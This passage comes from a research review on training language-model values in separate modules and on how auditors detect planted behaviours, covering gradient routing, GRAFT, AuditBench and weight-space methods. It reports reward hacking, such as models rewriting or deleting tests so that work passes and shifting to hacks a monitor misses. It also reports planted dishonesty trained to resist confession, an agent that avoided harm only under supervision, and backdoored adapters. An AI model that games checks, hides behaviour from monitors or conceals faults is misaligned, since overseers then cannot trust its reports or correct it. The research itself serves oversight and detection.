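GRAM's modules also combined better than the adapters did. With only the virology module on, GRAM and the adapters both did well on virology. Turning on all four modules didn't change GRAM's virology score, but summing all four adapters lowered the scores on every subject. This is the best result so far on the stability test, and it is surprising because GRAM never trained with all its modules on. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation. Core robustness, which trains the core to work alongside modules it doesn't need, may contribute.

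The separation also held when the number and strength of the modules changed. With 4 to 20 story topics in separate modules, retained topics scored about 0.9 and removed topics between 0.65 and 0.74. In the 800-million-parameter model, raising one module's strength from 0 to 1 gradually restored performance on its subject and left general performance unchanged. These tests measured only how well the model predicts text, so they would probably miss the changes in tone or caution that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

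Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models scored lower on removed subjects, and retraining them on a fixed number of examples restored less of that performance. Filtered models showed the same trend. This is probably because small models mostly learn language in general, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge, which is lost when the subject is removed. General scores and scores on retained subjects stayed close to those of filtered models, except that GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters. They trace this to a change in how they added up gradients between updates. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

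### EMO: documents in place of labels

All these methods need someone to name the subjects in advance. So do FlexOlmo and BTX, two earlier designs that divide the training data into fixed domains, train an expert on each and merge the experts into one model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to do without such labels, starting from the observation that the words in a document usually concern the same subject.

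EMO is a mixture of experts that restricts all tokens in a training document to the same pool of experts. The router averages its probabilities over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. For example, if four experts have averages of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and the pool has room for two, it contains experts 1 and 3. A token with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would normally go mainly to expert 2, but EMO restricts it to experts 1 and 3 and rescales their probabilities to 0.5 each.

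The real model has 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, and about 14 billion parameters. Training varied the pool size at random for each document so that the model would work with subsets of many sizes. Wang and colleagues also had to balance the use of experts over many documents at once, because the usual penalty for uneven use covers only a few documents at a time and so pushes the words of a single document towards different experts.

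EMO's developers tested it by keeping the routed experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, and deleting the other routed experts. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on exam questions, and with an eighth it lost about 3. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data lost about 10 and 15 points. With no experts deleted, EMO was roughly as good as the ordinary model, though slightly worse on four of the five sets of benchmarks. EMO's experts also formed groups that matched topics such as health or US politics, while the ordinary model's groups matched types of word, such as prepositions.

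These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject. An auditor would also want to know whether the rest of the model can still do physics after the physics experts are deleted. As future directions, Wang and colleagues propose uses that depend on deletion removing the ability, such as switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children. They also suggest that developers could eventually monitor which experts are active and look more closely if, say, a mathematics answer relies on experts for creative writing.

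In another experiment relevant to separate version histories, they fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset alone. Testing an updated part by itself could therefore overestimate how well the whole system performs.

Document boundaries probably won't produce modules for values such as honesty. They can separate medicine from politics because few documents are about both, but documents on either topic can be honest or dishonest. EMO formed a group of experts for spam, which may be the closest this method can get to a module for a value.

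### Why capabilities and dispositions pose different problems

Cloud and colleagues discuss whether gradient routing would work as well for dispositions as for capabilities. They speculate that each is easy at one stage and hard at another:

| | Isolating it during training | After removing the module |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hard, because capabilities depend on each other | Easy, because further training can repair the model |
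| Disposition | Easy | Hard, because the rest of the model faces unfamiliar situations and further training may change its dispositions |

Hacking and defending computers require much the same skills, so it would be difficult to put the ability to hack in its own module. But it might be much easier to separate the inclination to attack other people's computers from the inclination to protect them.

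When Cloud and colleagues removed a virology module from a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 1.69 on virology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the removal initially did more damage to general performance than to virology. They repaired the model by training it briefly on web text, then trained it on two virology documents to test how much virology it would regain. The final losses were 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. This kind of repair is acceptable when the target is knowledge, because web text without virology won't teach the model much virology. No text is equally safe for repairing a model after removing a disposition to deceive, since almost any training could affect how honest the model is.

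Cloud and colleagues' own small experiment on behaviour shows the other difficulty. They trained an agent to go to the diamond on a five-by-five grid that also contained a ghost. The training program had information about which of the two the agent reached in only some of the episodes. They used those episodes to route diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking into separate modules, then switched off the ghost module. With information about 5% of the squares, this method worked about as well as others did with six times as much. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid the ghost only when it was being supervised.

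But the agent without its ghost module still walked onto the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The diamond module had learned to find diamonds but had never been trained to avoid ghosts. Similarly, a model without its deception module might still lie when lying is the easiest way to be helpful.

Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible with any method if a capability overlaps heavily with others that developers want to keep. They also don't know whether GRAM's separation would strengthen or weaken during instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. This is a serious gap for value modules, because developers try to instil most of an assistant's values at that stage.

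### Routing a disposition: reward hacking

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient routing on a disposition, reward hacking, during that later stage. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developers didn't intend. A monitor can flag such answers so that they earn less, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

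GRAFT uses the monitor only to decide which parameters to update. It adds two adapters to a frozen model, the first to keep and the second to delete. Answers that the monitor flags update only the second adapter, and all other answers update both. At intervals, developers also train the model on separate tasks with only the first adapter on. After training, they delete the second adapter.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model had to return both its solution and the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first of these.

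| Set-up | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, second adapter removed | Nearly none |

With the penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and deleted the check instead, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible, GRAFT's final model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model. The comparison without routing shows that removing an adapter isn't enough on its own.

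Ward and colleagues are cautious about why the method works. In the arithmetic experiment, the hidden kinds of cheating never became common, probably because the model had already found an easier kind, so the experiment doesn't show that the second adapter absorbed them. Six experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty taught the model to use "indeed" every time, whereas GRAFT suppressed all four words. In some of these experiments, the model used hidden hacks throughout training, and removing the adapter still got rid of most of them. But gradient measurements didn't show the clear pattern that Shilov's group had found, so the evidence that dispositions are absorbed is weak.

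Practice with one adapter partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar situations, because the model spends some of its training in the form it will have after the removal. Leaving out this practice made no significant difference in the arithmetic experiment, but in the six small experiments it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two cases and below that of the untrained model in a third. Practice tasks that leave no room for cheating can be hard to find, but Ward and colleagues also got good results without them in the six small experiments, where the model practised on the original tasks with a penalty for flagged answers.

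They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, with labels on only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with routing never did. The original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time, and a model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced little cheating, so the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

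If removing the adapter had only deleted what the model learned from cheating, the result should have resembled the model trained only on honest examples, but it did not. The remaining adapter may have learned to counteract cheating. That would matter to auditors because part of the change in the model's disposition to cheat would then lie outside the module meant to contain it.

Reward hacking is also convenient to isolate because it consists of separate acts that a program or another model can often recognise, and because developers are happy to delete it. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to hide its cheating from the monitor. An auditor could therefore leave the second adapter on, instead of deleting it, and study what the rewards had taught.

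Developers would want to keep what an honesty module holds, and they would have to decide which answers may change it. If an answer that serves several values, such as the warning about two medicines, updates every module, the modules will all learn some of the same things. None of these studies routed several values at once, so it is unknown whether absorption would distribute such answers sensibly among the modules or concentrate most of them in whichever module learned fastest.

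## Trials of auditing with and without a separate module

Keeping a function in one module helps an auditor only if the auditor can work out from the module what the function is. Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. In most of these trials, the auditor gets an undivided model. In a few, mostly from 2026, the auditor also gets the planted change separately from the rest of the model. These trials come closest to showing how much separate value modules would help auditors.

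### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest set of such trials, AuditBench, by planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours are dishonest. For example, one model invents citations about AI safety, and another cheats on impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. "Transcript" models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document" models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. All the models were then trained not to confess. The milder version of this training had them imitate evasive answers, and the stronger version, called KTO, also penalised confessions.

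The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
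| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. The helper model writes up to 100 prompts for the chosen method and returns all the results at once.

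The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box tools, which examine or change the model's internal activity, raised the agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document models with the milder training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. The training mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on document models with the milder training and 22.2% of the time on transcript models with the stronger training. On the latter, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

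Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. For the model that cheats at programming, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A readable module could likewise provide good evidence and still not help an auditor.

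Honesty steering adds a direction for honesty to the model's activations, which is much like switching on a very simple honesty module. It was the least successful tool because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating them. An auditor who compares a model's answers with an honesty module on and off could be misled in the same way.

### Auditors who received the adapter

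Sheshadri and colleagues made each AuditBench model from two adapters. They trained one to produce the behaviour, froze it, trained a second to stop the model from admitting to it, and added both to the original weights. The auditing agent was given only the combined model, and none of its tools gave it access to either adapter or to the original model for comparison. The success rates above are therefore for auditing an undivided model.

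Before the second adapter was added, many of the models, especially the document models, readily admitted their behaviour when asked. An auditor who could switch that adapter off might have needed only to ask the model about its behaviour. A real system is unlikely to have its concealment in a separate file, but a version saved before the model learned to conceal would serve the same purpose.

Later work did give auditors the change in weights. A forum post, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, describes subtracting the original weights from an AuditBench model's and reducing each matrix of differences to rank 1. Success rates were 85–98% on document models and 18–38% on transcript models. Text completion with a helper had already reached 83–87% on document models without access to weights. The auditing set-ups may differ, but the weight difference doesn't seem to have added much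 where black-box tools already worked. *LoRAcles* trains language models to answer questions about an adapter from its weights, and reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench.

A related approach gets the model to describe itself. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that can be added to a fine-tuned model to make it answer questions about how it differs from the original. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled this up by training one adapter across hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. An AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter and 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best black-box tool, so the real advantage may be small. The adapter also makes models describe behaviours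 they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's training.

One of their smaller experiments is directly relevant to the shared trunk. The model described a behaviour in 22–26% of answers when they planted it after training the introspection adapter, but in 8–10% when it was already in the model they trained the adapter on. They tested only two behaviours, but the result suggests that an auditor can find what a module adds more easily than what was already in the trunk.

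### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has the original model can also compare its internal activity with that of the fine-tuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models with narrow training, including some that had learned false facts and some with emergent misalignment. Their method has three steps:

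1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and average the difference in their middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens.
2. Find the words that each average difference makes most likely.
3. Add a stronger version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the passages were not about finance. Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and graded its description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 means the agent identified the broad aim, and a grade of 4 or 5 means it also identified specific details.

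| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent could send each prompt to both models and compare the answers, as an auditor could by switching a module on and off. Comparing answers was often not enough, even with ten times as many prompts, and the advantage came from comparing activity inside the models.

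Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input, much as the constant part of an adapter pushes every input the same way. When they removed the trace, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well and, in two of three cases, predicted ordinary text better.

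Mixing ordinary text into the training weakens the traces. Even one ordinary passage for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, agents no longer averaged above a grade of 2. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases. Mixing may also help explain AuditBench's results, since half of the transcript models' initial training was ordinary conversations.

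An honesty adapter probably falls between these extremes. Its training examples share a purpose but can be about anything, so its trace could be much fainter than that of a model trained on baking. A developer can make the same comparison without modules by keeping a copy of the undivided model from before the training. Modules, however, provide a separate difference for each value instead of one for all of them.

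### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

Reading the weight file directly would save the auditor from running the model at all. But as the first section explained, different pairs of A and B can have the same product, so the numbers in the file have no fixed meaning. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, deal with this by rewriting the product as a sum of simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

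AB = σ1u1v1ᵀ + … + σrurvrᵀ

Each v is a direction that the adapter responds to, the matching u is the direction in which it pushes the output, and σ is the strength of the push. Suppose A is the column (3, 4) and B is the row (1, 0). Then σ is 5, u is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (1, 0). Doubling A and halving B changes every non-zero number in the file but leaves σ, u and v the same. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the strongest of these directions to monitor what fine-tuning has added to a model.

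Han and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about an adapter from its decomposed weights. It predicted adapters' scores on school science questions to within about 0.3 percentage points on average. For image adapters, it identified which facial features were in the training pictures with an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC was only 0.61, not much better than guessing, for language adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, which are the closest of these to value adapters.

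Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested adapters that were about values. They were made by training Llama 3.2 3B on people's preferences between answers, with the preferences reversed. Eight adapters reversed preferences about harmlessness and six about helpfulness. A simple classifier given only the weights distinguished the two kinds perfectly, and also distinguished both from ten normal adapters.

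This result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the test sets had only two to five adapters of each kind. All the reversed adapters were also trained with the same random seed on the same 200 examples, and the adapters within each kind seem to have differed mainly in how long they were trained. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise two sets of training examples instead of two values.

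The classifier also failed on adapters that Paul built from directions in the model's activity, without training. It rated every one of them healthier than every adapter with reversed preferences. These constructed adapters made the model write gibberish, so working adapters might have given a different result. The classifier's ratings were also only a rough guide to behaviour. It flagged both kinds of reversed adapter with near certainty, but the model complied with 26.6% of harmful requests when harmlessness was reversed and 15.3% when helpfulness was reversed, compared with 11.2% for normal adapters.

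### Known types and unknown aims

Paul's classifier had labelled examples of its target, but an auditor often has to find an aim that nobody has described. Two studies of backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger, show how much harder detection is without such examples. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that learned from known examples and made no errors on new adapters for three families of models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an original model and two adapters as plain text, and asked which adapter had the backdoor. Astra had no labelled examples and couldn't run code. It was right in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than guessing.

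Astra did better when the bad behaviour was always on. One adapter made a small Qwen model lie constantly, another made it run a scam, and two harmless ones gave it odd personalities. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, although the trials weren't fully independent because they reused the same four adapters. But Astra never worked out what either malicious adapter did, even though it had the complete file for the lying adapter, the closest thing in these trials to a dishonesty module. Goworek and colleagues expect that programming tools would help.

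A smaller adapter leaves less to read, but what remains is not necessarily clearer. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B on examples of step-by-step reasoning. It produced 73–90% of the improvement of full fine-tuning with less than 0.03% as many parameters. The adapter's whole state at any token is 448 numbers, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. A language model judged 22% of them to have one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for Qwen's ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on the 448 numbers did better, with 62% of its features judged clear. Attempts to confirm the meanings by steering the model were inconclusive, and noticeable effects took more than 50 times the normal strength.

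Auditors can also easily find a meaning they expect to find. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) describes converting the strongest directions of three adapters into words. The adapters were for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one combination of layer and direction, so an auditor who searched for a particular command would usually have found it, whatever the adapter did.

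Some audits may not require access to the weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models audited small networks that make clinical predictions. A language model that could query the network and use a calculator was able to carry out a routine audit from start to finish. A short script did equally well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for.

### The number of combinations

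Even an auditor who understood every module would have to test them together. If each of n modules can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations with at least one module on, so three modules give 7 combinations and ten give 1,023. An AuditBench agent writes about 400,000 tokens in its 16 runs on one model with one tool. Auditing all 1,023 combinations the same way would take about 409 million tokens.

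Router weights make the number of possible settings far larger. If each module's weight could take five values from 0 to 1, ten modules would have 9,765,625 settings. In H3Fusion, the router picks two of three experts at each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-2 7B, so a token can take any of 3³² (about 1.9 quadrillion) routes through the network.

Auditors can reduce the work by skipping settings that the system never uses. If a company always runs all its modules at fixed weights, only that combination needs approval, and testing other combinations is useful mainly for tracing the cause of a problem. Auditors can also assume that modules interfere only in pairs, in which case ten modules require 10 tests of single modules and 45 of pairs. A behaviour that takes three modules to produce would not appear in any of these 55 tests, so auditors should still test the complete system.

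### What modules offer an oversight team

Even if nobody can interpret the weights, modules could let the people responsible for a system keep version records for each value, roll back a single change, assign responsibility, and retest only what has changed. Leakage affects these uses very differently.

Version records are the least affected, because they describe files. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether the honesty adapter in use is the one that auditors approved. The records must also cover the trunk, the router and the rule for combining modules. They depend on careful record-keeping, and Han and colleagues note that many shared adapters have incomplete metadata and few training details.

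Rolling back the entire system works despite leakage, since it restores exactly what ran before. Rolling back one module, such as the helpfulness module, is riskier because it may create a combination of versions that nobody has tested. If a company has three modules, each now in its fourth version, and has always updated one at a time, it has run at most 10 of the 64 possible combinations. An undivided model avoids this problem because every saved version is a complete system, although the copies take up far more space.

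When a change to one module can also affect other values, a team can still be responsible for its module, but not for a whole value. If the helpfulness team's update makes the model less honest, the honesty team has made no mistake and may have no way to fix it. A company could give each value an owner, who would check that value's column of the effect matrix whenever any team changed a module. A module's name shouldn't determine who is responsible for a value. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) describes an audit of 25 named software modules in an AI agent, conducted to find out what each one really computes and whether the result can affect what the agent does. Those modules were program code, but auditors can ask the same two questions about a trained module labelled "honesty".

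Targeted retesting is the benefit that leakage reduces most. If ten modules were independent, an auditor would have to repeat only one test after a developer updated one of them. If any combination of modules can interact, the auditor has to retest 512 of the 1,023 combinations, which saves only half the work. If modules interfere only in pairs, the auditor repeats 10 of 55 tests. Developers would therefore have to measure interference before relying on the saving. GRAM is a better candidate for targeted retesting than a set of ordinary adapters because its virology score stayed the same with its other modules on.

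### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have planted the same behaviour in a modular system and an undivided one and compared how well auditors found it. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that separately trained specialist models are easier to audit because reviewers can follow their explicit reasoning steps and check their code. That argument depends more on how the models write their answers than on whether their parameters are separate.

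A fair trial would have to separate two things that modular design changes at once, namely how developers train the system and what they let the auditor see. That takes four groups of auditors:

| | Combined weights only | Combined weights and the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Values trained together | Group A | Group B: also gets the trunk and one overall weight change |
| Values trained separately | Group C | Group D: also gets the trunk and each module, with switches |

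Comparing groups A and B would show how much having the trunk helps. Comparing B and D would show how much splitting the values adds to that. The second comparison matters more because the developer of an undivided model could also provide the trunk. Comparing A and C would show whether separate training makes a model easier or harder to audit even when the auditor never sees the modules. The first version should use fixed module weights, since modules whose weights vary with the input can't be merged into a single set of weights. A later version could add a router.

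Where researchers plant the behaviour could decide the result. If they always put dishonesty in the honesty module, group D would have an unfair advantage. They should also put it in the helpfulness module, in the trunk, or in two modules that produce it only together, without telling the auditors where it is. AuditBench's test of 50 scenarios per model could help them check that the behaviour is equally strong in every system. They should mix ordinary data into the training so that the behaviour doesn't leave unrealistically clear traces.

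All four groups would need the same agent and the same number of tokens and queries, and time spent reading module files would count against the budget. Some systems should have no planted behaviour, because a company that acts on an audit also needs to know how often auditors raise false alarms, and AuditBench lets an agent make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

A trial would need about 385 independent audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50%. AuditBench has 896 runs per tool, but they cover only 14 behaviours. Repeated runs on one model tend to succeed or fail together, so adding behaviours would be more useful than adding runs.

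A cheaper trial could start with AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, training data and methods. One group of auditors would get the merged model, as before. A second would also get the original model and one merged weight change. A third would get the original model, with the behaviour adapter and the concealment adapter in separate, unlabelled files. Comparing the groups would measure how much having the parts helps auditors, though neither adapter was trained to instil a value such as honesty.
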